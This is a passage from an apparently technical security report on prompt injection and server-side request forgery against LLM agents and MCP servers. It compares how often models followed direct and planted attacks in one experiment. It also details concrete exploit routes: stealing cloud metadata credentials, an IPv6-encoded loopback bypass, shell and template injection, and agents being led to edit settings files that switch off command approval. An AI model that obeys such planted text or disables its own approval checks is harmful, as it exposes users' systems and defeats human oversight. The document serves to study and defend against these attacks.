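| Qwen3 Coder 480B | 9 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
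| GPT-oss 120B | 3 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0 | 7 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With the hardened prompt, none of the direct scenarios succeeded on any model.

### What the model contributed

With the ordinary prompt, direct attacks succeeded in 143 of 280 trials. They succeeded in all 40 trials against Llama 3.3 and in none against GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6. The application and its flaw were the same in every trial, so these results support the paper's conclusion that exploitation depends strongly on the model.

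A model's refusal in one scenario did not reliably predict refusal in the others. Gemini 3 Pro Preview never probed a port but made the destructive change every time. GPT-oss also made the change in all ten trials, although it never produced the user list. Models may be more likely to refuse a port probe because it resembles hacking more than a routine-sounding administrative request does, but the experiment did not test this.

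The scoring may also explain some of the zeros. GPT-oss could have fetched the user list and then declined to repeat people's phone numbers. In that case, the researchers would have recorded a failed attack even though the server had sent the forged request. The same doubt applies to most of the other zeros outside the blind column. Claude Opus 4.6 is an exception because, according to the paper, it did not run the fetch in any trial.

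Blind attacks succeeded 24 times in 70, compared with 50 for visible changes. Scoring can't explain the difference, because a blind attack only had to trigger the request to count as a success, which is an easier standard to meet. The models must have sent fewer requests in the blind trials. They may have reacted to the wording or to the empty replies from earlier trials in the same conversation.

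The models ranked differently in vulnerability to the planted review than to the chat messages. Qwen3 Coder and DeepSeek R1 followed nearly every direct request, but the review never succeeded against either. GPT-oss never revealed the user list when asked directly, but the review succeeded against it five times in ten, and the published example of a review contains a request for that same list. A company that tests its assistant only by typing hostile messages into the chat could therefore overestimate or underestimate the risk from planted text.

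A planted review that worked also did less for the attacker than the table suggests. In the published example, the agent leaked the administrators' contact details to the innocent user, but the attacker received nothing and would need a further step to get the data out. Deleting a user would need no such step, although the paper has no separate results for planted reviews that get the agent to make a change.

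### What the hardened prompt changed

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian found that hardening the prompt increased successful attacks from the planted review from 6 to 10 on Llama 3.3 and reduced them from 5 to 0 on GPT-oss.

The experiment can't support the second half of that conclusion, because the review changed along with the prompt. When testing the hardened prompt, the researchers added a false notice to the review saying that the internal address was now on the permitted list. Separating the two effects would require testing both reviews with both prompts, but the results cover only the original review with the ordinary prompt and the adapted review with the hardened one. The data therefore fit two explanations. The false notice might have raised Llama's score to 10 with the ordinary prompt too, or it may have worked only because of the hardening, since an announcement that a list has been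 extended is more convincing when the model has been given a list.

A second problem is that the trials ran in one conversation, so each answer became part of the context for the next trial and the ten trials were not independent. According to the paper, Claude Opus 4.6 refused at length at first and almost in single words by the end. A model that has complied once may likewise keep complying because its earlier answer serves as an example. The score of 10 on Llama could be close to one success followed by nine repetitions. Even with independent trials, a rise from 6 to 10 could be due to chance.

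Llama 3.3 had an explicit list of permitted addresses and an instruction to refuse all others, yet it requested an unlisted internal address and repeated the contents. Regardless of the comparison, this single success shows that a list in the prompt does not reliably block forbidden requests. According to the paper, the list catches forbidden addresses in the direct scenarios before the model's reasoning can act on them. This cannot be right for TicketOracle, where only the model applies the list.

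The paper describes adding the false notice only to the review. A direct message with a similar notice might have worked as well, so the results also don't show that planted text is better than a chat message at defeating a hardened prompt.

The GPT-oss result is better evidence for hardening because the attack stopped working even though the researchers had rewritten it to get around the new prompt. But the false notice could also have made the review look more suspicious. The other five models scored zero under both conditions, so their results could not have shown an improvement.

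Other experiments make it less likely that hardening alone made Llama more vulnerable. *Analyzing the Narration Gap in LLM-Solver Loops* (2026) tests models that report the answer from a solver, a program that works out answers to formal problems, against injections meant to reverse the reported answer. With the same injections before and after hardening, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 14%. The rate fell from 54% to 24% on a Llama model and from 91% to 26% on gpt-oss. The study separately tested two injections written to defeat the hardening, and adding another claim of system authority helped the attacker little. The task is quite different from fetching an address, but the design separates the effects that TicketOracle combines.

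*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test, in which agents with command-line access worked through long tasks. Hardening the prompt reduced the average attack success rate from 58.2% to 14.3%. The 58.2% is high because it comes from a subset of difficult cases, whereas the average across the whole benchmark without defences was 19.6%. The hardened prompt also made some models worse at their ordinary tasks.

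There is slight evidence that a prompt-based defence can backfire. In *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think*, Zhu, Dong and colleagues (2026) attacked nine open models in simulated banking tasks. One defence, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text, raised the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-14B from 82% by about one percentage point, or around six more successes in 576 cases. That increase is far too small to suggest that the larger jump on Llama is typical.

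All seven models in the TicketOracle experiment date from April 2026 or earlier, and Llama 3.3 came out in December 2024, so the table is a poor guide to choosing a model now. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian observe that newer models resist simple injections better, and telling a model to ignore previous instructions no longer worked reliably for them. But Gemini 3 Pro Preview, one of the newest models they tested, made the destructive change ten times out of ten. A company that switches to another model, even a newer one, could make an old SSRF flaw exploitable without changing its own code.

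## Forged requests in company tool servers, and how to block them

A tool that refuses requests to internal addresses gives the same protection whichever model the company uses. Without this check, the potential harm depends on where the tool runs, because a forged request has the same access as the machine that sends it.

### What an inside position is worth

Many internal services, like the shop's stock-control page, have no login because their developers rely on the firewall to block outside access. Others, like TicketOracle's administrative interface, listen only on a loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine. A tool server on that machine can still reach them.

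Metadata services rely on a similar kind of trust. A program in the cloud needs credentials to open a storage bucket or a database, and storing permanent keys on every machine is risky. On Amazon Web Services (AWS), an administrator can instead attach a role, a set of permissions, to a virtual machine. Programs on the machine then get temporary credentials for that role from the metadata service. AWS's *Add defense in depth against open firewalls, reverse proxies, and SSRF vulnerabilities* explains that the service has a fixed address that only software on the machine can reach. In the service's first version, a program can get the credentials with an ordinary GET request, which an unprotected page fetcher can send.

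Attackers stole credentials this way before companies had agents. Google Cloud describes how a group it calls UNC2903 attacked servers running Adminer, a web tool for managing databases. The group got a server to request a page from a machine the group controlled, and that machine redirected the server to the metadata service. Adminer treated the reply as an error and displayed it, including the credentials. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* (2026) argues that agents mostly amplify familiar cloud risks like this one.

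The value of stolen credentials depends on the role's permissions. If the role can only read a bucket of product photos, the attacker can't use the credentials for anything else. Administrators often give a tool server a much broader role because it has to serve many kinds of request.

### What AWS's second version changes

AWS introduced a second version of its metadata service in 2019. A program must first send a PUT request to get a secret token, then include that token in a header of every later request. The token lasts up to six hours and works only from the machine that requested it. A page fetcher that sends only GET requests with fixed headers can't get a token, so it can't get credentials.

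AWS added two measures against other mistakes. The service refuses to issue a token if the request has an X-Forwarded-For header, which proxies normally add to requests they forward. The reply containing the token also has a default hop limit of 1. Each device that forwards a packet subtracts one from this limit and discards the packet at zero, so the token can't leave a machine misconfigured as a router. The hop limit offers little protection against SSRF, because the vulnerable program usually runs on the machine itself.

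After analysing real vulnerabilities, AWS concluded that the PUT request and token together protect against "the vast majority" of SSRF flaws. An attacker who controls both the request method and the headers could still bypass both. This exception may matter more for agents than for web forms, because some agents have a general-purpose request tool that lets the model choose the method and headers. Such an agent could request a token, read it in the reply and use it in the next call. Version 2 also can't stop an attacker who already runs code on the machine.

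Version 2 of the metadata service protects a machine only if the machine rejects version 1. According to AWS's *Configure the Instance Metadata Service options*, a new machine accepts both unless someone has required version 2 at launch, in the account settings or in the machine image. Tafani-Dereeper (2025), in *Key learnings from the 2025 State of Cloud Security study*, reported that one in two AWS virtual machines enforced version 2, and that older machines were less likely to do so. Software on the other half may well use version 2 already, but an attacker can use version 1 while the machine still accepts it.

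Containers package programs so that several can run separately on one machine. A container's network can add a hop, so a hop limit of 1 may prevent a program inside from getting a token. AWS's *IMDSv2* explains that Amazon Linux 2023 requires version 2 but sets the limit to 2 for this reason. The higher limit helps legitimate programs in containers get tokens, but it can also help a vulnerable tool server in a container get one. If nothing on the machine needs AWS permissions, an administrator can turn off the metadata service.

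### MarkItDown and Microsoft's answer

In January 2026, the security company BlueRock disclosed an SSRF flaw in Microsoft's MCP server for MarkItDown, a program that converts documents to Markdown, much like the separate product Markdownify. According to Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways*, the server would fetch any address it received, including internal web pages and files. On an AWS machine that accepted version 1 of the metadata service, an attacker could use the flaw to obtain the machine's credentials. Bishop Fox, a security consultancy, notes that the conversion tool had no validation to block internal addresses.

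A Microsoft spokesperson told the news site Dark Reading that the scenario "does not create significant risk for our customers" because a user would have to deliberately use the feature in an unintended way.

Microsoft gave a fuller argument after OX Security told it in December 2025 that the same server could read arbitrary local files. OX Security's *New MCP Security Flaws* quotes Microsoft's reply that the server was "working as designed". Microsoft pointed out that the server has only the privileges of the user who starts it and by default accepts connections only from the same machine. It also said that the documentation clearly says the server has no authentication. The README reproduced in Socket's *markitdown-mcp* does include that warning and recommends keeping the server local.

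This is a reasonable defence of a program that people use to convert their own files, since it can open only what they could open themselves. It is much weaker when an agent uses the program. Microsoft assumes that the user chooses the address, but in an agent the model writes it, possibly after reading a stranger's text. Accepting only local connections doesn't help if the agent runs on the same machine, because the server will accept the agent's calls.

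An attacker can therefore trigger the forged request by planting text, without an account or network access to the server, if the agent has the tool and the model follows the instructions. Getting the credentials out would take a further step. If an administrator makes the server reachable over a network, anyone who can connect can call the tool directly.

A restriction in a tool's description does not block forged requests unless the server enforces it. Another Microsoft server, the Microsoft Learn MCP Server, had a tool for reading documentation whose description required a link from the microsoft.com domain. Tenable's *TRA-2025-36* reports that the server did not enforce this, so a remote caller could supply a link to any host without logging in.

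### Two separate flaws in Azure MCP Server

Azure MCP Server lets agents manage resources in Microsoft's Azure cloud. Two of its flaws became public in March 2026, and some secondary accounts confuse them. Microsoft's record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2026-26118* (2026), covers only the SSRF flaw. Token Security's *MCPwned* (2026) describes a code-execution flaw that its researcher Ariel Simon found.

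| | SSRF flaw | Code-execution flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | CVE-2026-26118 | None in Token Security's account |
| Severity | 8.8 out of 10 | None in Token Security's account |
| Publication | 10 March 2026 | 26 March 2026 |
| What the attacker needs | Authorised access with low privileges | Network access to the server, but no login |
| Microsoft's repair | Versions 1.0.2 and 2.0.0-beta.17 | Removal of the vulnerable tool and the old network connection method |

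The SSRF and code-execution flaws differ in type, required access and fix, so the CVE number and the score of 8.8 apply only to the SSRF flaw. The code-execution research also appears to be older, since a sample storage link in Token Security's article dates from August 2025, six months before Microsoft reserved the CVE number.

Microsoft's record of the SSRF flaw gives few details. It describes an "authorized attacker" who could gain higher privileges over a network without any action by another user, but it does not establish whether planted text would be enough to exploit the flaw. An agent that uses the server already has authorised access, so an attacker might be able to exploit the flaw through the agent, depending on which tool call triggers the forged request. The US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation in its March assessment.

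Token Security details the other flaw, which was in a tool that ran Azure's command-line program with arguments written by the model. Simon could not add a second command, because the server passed the entire input to that one program. But the program had a legitimate function that downloaded files from cloud storage and could overwrite existing files. He used it to replace a start-up script with his own. When the machine ran the script, he could read the server's Azure credentials.

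Simon first triggered this by asking a model connected to the server in plain language. The model did not always respond the same way to the same prompt, so he wrote a program that called the server directly. An attacker with network access to the server therefore did not need a model. An attacker without network access could plausibly have planted text that led a model to make the same tool call, but Token Security did not test this.

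The server also used the same Azure identity for every client. Anyone who could connect had that identity's permissions, which Token Security expected to be broad because they had to cover developers, administrators and other staff. Microsoft later released a version that requires a login and uses the permissions of the person making the request. An agent that follows planted text can then do only what its user is allowed to do, but a cloud administrator's permissions are still broad.

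SSRF flaws have continued to appear in agent products. *CVE-2026-69435*, an October 2026 entry in the database of threat-intelligence company OffSeq, describes a critical SSRF flaw in Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent that involved missing authorisation controls. An SSRF flaw can also be a step towards code execution, as Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* shows for the mcp-atlassian server.

### When a malicious server targets the client

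An MCP server can also make the client send a forged request. Before a client can use a server that requires OAuth, it has to find out where to obtain an access token. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes how this discovery process can go wrong:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses the request and supplies the address of a document describing its login requirements.
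2. The client fetches that document, which contains the address of an authorisation server.
3. The client fetches the authorisation server's own description, which lists further addresses for logging in and obtaining a token.

A malicious server can supply an internal address at any of these points. The client then sends a request to that address from its own position in the network, and error messages or later steps of the login may pass details of the reply back to the malicious server. The token request is normally a POST request, which is meant for submitting data, so it could also change something on an internal service.

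In this attack, ordinary client software follows addresses supplied by the server, so the attacker doesn't need to plant text or rely on a mistake by the model. Training the model or hardening its prompt therefore has no effect. The attack works only if the company connects a client to a malicious server or the attacker takes over a server the company already uses. A client on a laptop may expose the office network, while one in a hosted agent service may expose the provider's cloud network and metadata service.

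The guidance requires clients deployed on servers to consider SSRF and take appropriate measures. It recommends specific measures, such as accepting only HTTPS addresses in production and blocking internal address ranges, but does not require them. The HTTPS rule alone would prevent a direct request to AWS's metadata service, which uses unencrypted HTTP.

OffSeq's *Obot* (2026) describes a related flaw in Obot, a platform for managing MCP servers. The forged address was the one given for the remote MCP server itself, so the platform could send a request to the wrong place before discovery began.

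### Checking where a request will go

The safest fetching tool doesn't accept an address. For example, a shop's tool might take only a shipment number. A tool that needs to reach only a few known sites can let the model choose from a list of them.

Developers can lose this protection when they adapt a tool, as happened with JPMorgan Chase's documentation-search server. The bank based the server on an AWS project that never fetched an address supplied by the caller. JPMorgan's version had two tools that did, one of which checked the domain against a list of permitted sites while the other accepted any address. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports that the independent researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin found this flaw and similar ones at Google, the software company Weaviate, a French government directorate and an Indonesian city. Mohiuddin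 says all five have fixed them. To avoid JPMorgan's mistake, developers can put the check in a single function that every outgoing request must use.

Some agents do need to open arbitrary pages. Their fetching function can follow this procedure:

```
fetch(address, redirects_left):
    target = parse(address)
    refuse unless target.scheme is "https"
    ips = resolve(target.host)
    refuse if ips is empty
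    refuse if any address in ips is not public
    reply = request(target, connect_to = ips[0],
                    follow_redirects = no)
    if reply is a redirect:
        refuse if redirects_left is 0
        return fetch(reply.new_address, redirects_left - 1)
    return reply
```

Parsing splits the address into parts such as the scheme (`https`) and the host name. Requiring HTTPS rules out file addresses like those MarkItDown accepted, but it doesn't show where the host is. The tool described in INCIBE's *CVE-2026-81093* (2026) checked only that its input was a well-formed web address, so it accepted loopback addresses, private addresses and the metadata service's address.

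Next, the function resolves the host name by looking up its numerical IP addresses in the domain name system (DNS). Checking the name alone is not enough, because an attacker can register an ordinary-looking name and point it at a private address. The function must also refuse the request if the lookup finds nothing. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-80347* (2026) describes a server, mcp-fetch, that allowed such requests. Web addresses put brackets around IPv6 addresses, the newer, longer kind of IP address, and the server's check failed to remove them. It treated the bracketed address as a name, found no matching IP address and reported the destination as safe. The software that sent the request then removed the brackets and connected.

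Once the function has the IP addresses, it compares them with the ranges reserved for internal use. The protocol's guidance recommends blocking at least these:

| Range | Use |
|---|---|
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12 and 192.168.0.0/16 | Private networks |
| 127.0.0.0/8 and ::1 | Loopback |
| 169.254.0.0/16 | Link-local addresses, including cloud metadata services |
| fc00::/7 and fe80::/10 | Private and link-local IPv6 addresses |

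The number after the slash is how many leading bits the addresses in a range share, so 10.0.0.0/8 covers every address that begins with 10. A check needs to cover IPv6 as well as IPv4, because AWS can also make its metadata service available at an IPv6 address. Accepting only public addresses is safer than listing forbidden ranges, since a developer may overlook a range.

The function must then connect directly to the IP address it checked. If it instead passes the host name to software that looks it up again, an attacker who controls the name can give a public address for the check and an internal one for the connection, an attack called DNS rebinding. The function can still use the original name to verify the site's security certificate.

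Finally, the function has to repeat every check after a redirect. UNC2903 needed only one redirect to send Adminer to the metadata service. Google's MCP Toolbox for Databases had no restrictive redirect policy and no check on destination IP addresses. This flaw, CVE-2026-14540, has a severity score of 8.0. Stanciuc reports that Google's fix added protection against DNS rebinding and lists of allowed and blocked IP ranges.

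### How a text check failed in auth-fetch-mcp

The MCP server auth-fetch-mcp lets assistants read web pages that require a login. Its first published SSRF flaw arose because it did not validate addresses. GitLab's *GHSA-hv85-774v-26fg* (May 2026) lists theft of cloud credentials and probing of internal machines among the possible effects. Version 3.0.1 checked for private and loopback addresses, but an advisory published on 1 July showed how to bypass the check.

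The bypass works because the same IP address can be written in several ways. An IPv4 address has 32 bits, usually written as four decimal numbers. An IPv6 address has 128 bits, written as groups of hexadecimal digits. Software can write an IPv4 address in IPv6 form by adding the prefix `::ffff:`, so the loopback address `127.0.0.1` becomes `::ffff:127.0.0.1`.

Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-55211 · Npm · Auth-Fetch-Mcp* (2026) describes how version 3.0.1 handled that address. The standard address parser rewrote the last 32 bits in hexadecimal, where 127 is `7f`, producing `::ffff:7f00:1`. The security check removed the `::ffff:` prefix and tested whether the rest was an IPv4 address in decimal form. Because `7f00:1` is not, the code skipped its test for private IPv4 addresses and classified the destination as safe. The browser then connected to the machine's loopback address.

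| Host in the tool call | Host after parsing | Result in version 3.0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| `127.0.0.1` | `127.0.0.1` | Blocked |
| `::1` | `::1` | Blocked |
| `::ffff:127.0.0.1` | `::ffff:7f00:1` | Allowed |

All three addresses lead back to the same machine. The check matched two of the spellings but missed the third because it did not first convert that address into a number.

The conversion is simple arithmetic. If the last two hexadecimal groups are h and l, the four parts of the IPv4 address are

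⌊h / 256⌋, h mod 256, ⌊l / 256⌋, l mod 256.

Here h is `7f00`, or 32,512 in decimal, and l is 1. Dividing 32,512 by 256 gives 127 with no remainder, and dividing 1 by 256 gives 0 with a remainder of 1. The result is 127.0.0.1, which the existing test would have blocked.

This conversion fixes the published bypass, but some other spellings of an IP address may still get past the check. The Model Context Protocol guidance advises developers not to write IP validation themselves, because attackers use unusual encodings that custom code often misses. A well-maintained library can convert all the accepted spellings of an address to the same binary value before checking its range.

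One way to supply the address, according to Positive Technologies, is to plant text on a web page. The user must click a "Capture" button before the tool returns the page, but a user who trusts the agent may click it.

Public records disagree about the fix. Positive Technologies lists no fixed version, while NIST's *CVE-2026-49857 Detail* (2026) describes 3.0.1 as both the vulnerable version and the fixed one. A company relying on the NIST entry could keep running the vulnerable version, thinking it is safe.

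Another package, mcp-fetch-server, also needed a second repair. Snyk's *Server-side Request Forgery (SSRF) Affecting mcp-fetch-server package, versions <1.1.0* (2025) records its first SSRF flaw. On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) listed another in version 1.1.0, with a severity of 9.2 and no known exploitation. This time the fault was in the functions that validate the address and the IP address it resolves to, and version 1.2.0 fixes it. A tool can include the right checks and still be vulnerable if one of them is faulty, which is a good reason to add a barrier outside the tool.

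### Egress rules and isolation

An egress rule controls the connection itself, however the address is written. It also covers tools whose developers forgot to check addresses. A common rule for a page fetcher allows connections to the public internet and blocks those to internal networks. Companies can enforce it with a firewall or an egress proxy, a separate program that handles all outgoing requests. The protocol's guidance suggests Smokescreen, an open-source proxy from the payments company Stripe.

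If a tool server connects through a proxy, the proxy must do the final IP check. If the tool server checks a host name and then passes the name on, the proxy will look it up again and may get a different IP address. The tool server must also have no other way to make outbound connections.

The metadata service needs its own protection because it is local to the virtual machine, so requests to it don't pass through a firewall at the edge of the company's network. Administrators can block access with a firewall rule on the machine or turn the service off. AWS warns that turning it off will break any software that depends on it.

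Isolation reduces what a forged request can reach. The company can run the page fetcher on a separate machine with no cloud role, no stored secrets and no route to the internal network. A forged request from that machine gives an attacker little that they couldn't get from their own computer.

The isolated fetcher can't open internal pages that the agent legitimately needs, so the company has to provide a separate tool for those, with a proper login and a fixed set of destinations. The company must also maintain another machine and deal with legitimate requests that the rules block.

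Egress rules work best for agents with narrow jobs. The shop's assistant may need only a few carriers' sites, so a rule can block everything else, including an attacker's server. A research agent has to open whatever sites its searches find. A rule can still keep it out of the internal network, but it can't distinguish every attacker's site from a useful new source, so the agent could still send company data to an attacker. Requiring approval for each new site would interrupt the work and, as the Aider case suggests, might not reduce that risk by much.

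Administrators can also monitor connections for signs that a barrier has failed. *IMDS Abused*, from the cloud security company Wiz, describes a search for programs that had contacted the metadata service but don't normally do so. The search uncovered a previously unknown vulnerability that attackers were already exploiting. An isolated page fetcher has no reason to contact the metadata service, so even one attempt deserves investigation.

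## From planted text to running code

A forged request from an isolated page fetcher gives an attacker little, but many agents also have tools that start programs. Remote code execution (RCE) through such a tool lets the attacker do anything the program's account can do on that machine, such as read files, use stored credentials and install software. The code keeps running regardless of what the model writes next, so the attacker no longer depends on the model.

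Planted text can turn into running code by four routes, each with its own sink and its own weak component.

| Route | Path from planted text to sink | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Shell text | The model copies a value into a tool's argument, and the tool pastes it into a shell command | The tool's code |
| Evaluated output | The application passes the model's answer to a template engine or code interpreter | The application's code |
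| Command tool | The model writes a command, and the tool runs it as designed | The decision to give this tool to an agent that reads strangers' text |
| Writable configuration | The agent edits a settings file, and the host application later acts on it | The host, which lets the agent change the host's own controls |

### A value pasted into a shell command

Suppose the shop's assistant has a tool that searches the delivery log for a carrier's reference number, using the standard search program `grep`. A careless developer might write the first of these lines and a careful one the second:

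```
run_in_shell("grep " + reference + " delivery.log")
run_program(["grep", "-F", "--", reference, "delivery.log"])
```

The source is the delivery note, where the customer writes the reference. The model copies the reference into the tool's argument, and the unsafe handler joins it to the rest of the command. As with the photo site's file names, a command separator in the reference lets the customer add a command. The flaw is in the handler. The model may have done nothing unusual, since copying a reference from a note is part of the task.

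Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *MCPGuard* that some MCP servers paste arguments from the model into functions that run shell commands or evaluate code. Developers leave out checks on these arguments for flexibility or speed. Chi argues in *MCP STDIO Command Injection* that any server that builds commands this way is exploitable as soon as the model reads text an attacker controls. That is slightly too strong, because the model still has to copy the attacker's value intact.

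CVE-2025-5277, which Snyk disclosed in May 2025, is a command injection flaw in aws-mcp-server, a third-party open-source package that lets an agent use AWS's command-line program. According to the CVE record, an attacker can craft a prompt that, once the MCP client accesses it, runs arbitrary commands on the host. The mistake is easy to overlook in a tool meant to accept commands as text. A tool limited to AWS commands would expose only the AWS account, but this flaw also exposed the host and any other keys and files on it.

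The safer version of the log search passes the program's name and its arguments as separate items in a list. No shell interprets them, so a command separator in the reference is treated as text to search for. This fix resembles a parameterised database query and doesn't depend on how the model behaves.

Even with a list, many programs treat an argument that begins with a hyphen as an option, and some options write files or start other programs. This flaw is called argument injection. In the log search, `--` marks the end of the options, so `grep` treats everything after it as ordinary input. Not every program supports that marker, and some have harmful functions that need no option. In the Azure flaw, one program's download function was enough. A handler should therefore also check the value's format. If the carrier's references contain only letters and digits, the tool can reject everything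 else.

### Model output evaluated as code

Many applications build emails and reports with a template engine, a program that fills gaps in a prepared text, like the customer's name in a greeting. Engines such as Jinja2 also evaluate expressions inside the gaps, for example to add up the prices in an order. In some configurations, an expression can call the underlying programming language's functions and run an operating-system command.

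Developers can safely include a model's answer in a page by writing a fixed template and passing the answer in as a value, which the template engine inserts without evaluating. An application is vulnerable if it uses the answer as the template itself. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe an example from an earlier study of agents, in which a component passed the model's response directly to Jinja2. A user's message got the model to produce template syntax, and rendering the response ran a command on the server.

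That attack came from the user, but planted text could take the same path. If the shop's assistant drafts a reply that quotes the delivery note, and the application renders the draft as a template, any template expression in the note runs. The attack only requires the model to quote the customer accurately, so training the model to ignore planted instructions would not reliably prevent it.

Applications make the same mistake when they ask a model for a calculation and pass the answer to a general-purpose interpreter. This design was common before MCP. Some early frameworks had the model write a short program to answer the user's question, then ran it inside the application's process. Tong Liu and colleagues built LLMSmith (2024), which analysed the frameworks' source code to trace user input through the model to functions that execute code. The researchers then wrote prompts to exploit what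 it found. They found 20 vulnerabilities in 11 frameworks, and 11 of the vulnerabilities received CVE identifiers, according to Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian.

Developers can usually avoid evaluating model output as code. For example, a model handling an order can return item numbers and quantities, and ordinary code can check them and calculate the total. If the task requires the model to write a program, the application in effect has a command tool, and developers should isolate it as one.

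### Tools that are supposed to run commands

A coding agent has to install packages and run tests, so its developers give it a shell. An analyst's agent may also have a Python interpreter. Suppose a stranger opens an issue in a public repository that includes a "set-up step" to download and run a script. A developer asks the agent to fix the issue. The model treats the step as part of the job and writes the command, and the shell runs it.

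Here the source is the issue and the sink is the shell, but the tool's code contains no mistake. Escaping characters or passing arguments as a list would not help, because the attacker's command is a valid use of the tool. The company can only change which agents get the tool, what the tool's account can do, and when a person has to approve a command.

Approval works best for rare and recognisable actions. A coding agent may run hundreds of commands in a day, so developers commonly approve some of them in advance. Approving even one command that looks safe, such as the one that runs a project's tests, can make a list of permitted commands ineffective. Tests are programs, so an agent that can edit the test files and run them without asking can run any code. The same is true of build scripts and package installers.

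### Settings that the agent can rewrite

An agent may also be able to switch off the approval step. In August 2025 Microsoft fixed CVE-2025-53773, a flaw in GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio. In its advisory, Microsoft classed the flaw as command injection and warned that an unauthorised attacker could execute code locally. The security researcher Johann Rehberger, one of those who reported it, explained that Copilot could edit a project's settings file without asking. One setting in that file turned off confirmation for the agent's tools.

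The attack began with planted text in something Copilot read, such as a source file or a web page. The agent then used its file editor to change the setting that made the host application ask for approval before running commands. With that check off, the agent could run the attacker's command through its ordinary terminal tool. The fault was in treating a file that controlled the agent's permissions like any other project file, rather than in the terminal tool itself.

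Windsurf, another coding assistant, had a related flaw, CVE-2026-30615. Its agent could write to the file that lists the MCP servers to start on the developer's machine. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* describes an attack in which the developer visits a malicious website and copies a prompt that looks harmless. When Windsurf itself requests the site, it receives different content with planted instructions. The agent then adds an entry to the list without showing the developer the change, and Windsurf immediately runs the command in that entry.

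OX calls this a zero-click attack, but the label fits only the steps after the developer copied the prompt and gave it to Windsurf. Windsurf asked for no confirmation during those steps. Most coding tools ask the user before changing their MCP configuration, according to CSO Online's *RCE by design* (2026).

An approval prompt is useful only if it shows what will run and appears again when the command changes. In an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-54136, the coding tool Cursor didn't ask again when someone changed the command behind an entry the user had already approved. An attacker with write access to a shared project could get a harmless entry approved and replace its command later.

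A better repair is for the host to store its approval settings and server list outside the project, where the account that runs the agent's tools can't write. If these files have to stay in the project, the file tool can block changes to them, as long as it checks each file's real location. Otherwise the agent could change a protected file through a link with another name.

Finding every file that works as configuration is the hard part, because editors, shells, package managers and version-control programs read files that can specify programs to run. Developers can protect the obvious files, but they can't lock build scripts and tests that the agent was asked to edit.

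### Combining Anthropic's Git server with a file tool

Git, the version-control program that most developers use, has its own configuration file in each repository. On 20 January 2026, researchers at the security company Cyata disclosed three flaws in Anthropic's MCP server for Git. Petri describes what each one allows:

| Flaw | What it allows |
|---|---|
| CVE-2025-68143 | Creating a Git repository anywhere in the file system |
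| CVE-2025-68144 | Passing unchecked arguments to Git, a case of argument injection |
| CVE-2025-68145 | Reaching repositories outside the directories the user has approved |

An attacker could use these flaws to read, delete or overwrite files, and to run code if the agent also has a file-system tool, as coding agents often do. A Git repository's configuration can name a filter, a program that transforms files as Git stores or retrieves them. Filters have harmless uses, such as tidying line endings.

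In the combined attack, planted text first gets the agent to create a repository in a directory the file-system tool can write to. The agent then uses that tool to add a filter to the repository's configuration and specify which files it applies to. Finally, the agent asks the Git server to store a matching file, and Git runs the program named in the filter. Neither tool has a function for running commands, so a reviewer who read their descriptions separately would probably miss the danger.

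Anthropic released a patch in December 2025 that removed the tool for creating repositories and improved the server's validation. The Git server's flaw was that it worked outside the approved directories, but the filter mechanism is a normal part of Git, so a company may still be exposed if its file-system tool can write to the configuration of a repository that the Git server is allowed to use. Blocking the file tool from every `.git` directory prevents this.

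The server belongs to a collection that Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy* describes as reference implementations for teaching, not production-ready software. Developers copy examples, however, and Petri warns that third-party servers may have reproduced the same flaws. A copy made before December 2025 would not have received the patch.

### The dispute over MCP's local transport

Local MCP servers raise the more general question of who may choose the program that a host starts. A host communicates with a local server over stdio (standard input and output), the text channels that an operating system gives every program. The host has to start the server before it can use those channels, so its configuration contains a program name and a list of arguments. MCP's software development kit (SDK) starts that program with the host's own permissions.

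The SDK doesn't check that the configured program is an MCP server. If it isn't, the SDK reports an error only after the program has run, so anyone who can change the configuration can run a command on the host's machine. In April 2026, OX Security called this a critical architectural flaw. It reported in *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* that its researchers had run commands on six live commercial platforms and made more than 30 disclosures.

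Several of these products had put the configuration within reach of outsiders:

- LangFlow, a tool for building AI workflows, gave a session token to any visitor and let the holder configure a local server. OX found 915 LangFlow installations on the public internet.
- Letta AI's web page offered only remote servers, but its back end still accepted local ones. A logged-in user could alter the request and run a command on Letta's production machines.
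- Flowise allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. One of the permitted programs, a package runner, had an option for running any command, and OX got past the filter in a single step.

These three attacks targeted web applications that start MCP servers, and none needed a model to follow planted text. Only cases like Windsurf's involved an agent changing the configuration, so OX's totals are a poor measure of the risk from indirect prompt injection.

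The totals are also imprecise. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post that attacks Anthropic and promotes a rival product, breaks some of them down. It gives 73 million downloads for the Python SDK, 57 million for LiteLLM and 22 million for FastMCP, which add up to 152 million. Downloads are not installations, and because FastMCP depends on the SDK, some installations are probably counted twice. The post also reports that OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers, while the figure of 200,000 is an estimate.

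Anthropic declined to change the protocol. According to the same blog, the company told OX that "we believe that this design does represent a secure default". VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw* presents such wording as OX's account of Anthropic's response and reports that Anthropic's only on-the-record word was "expected". According to OX, Anthropic holds that developers must sanitise what reaches the SDK. The developers of LangChain and FastMCP took the same view of their own software.

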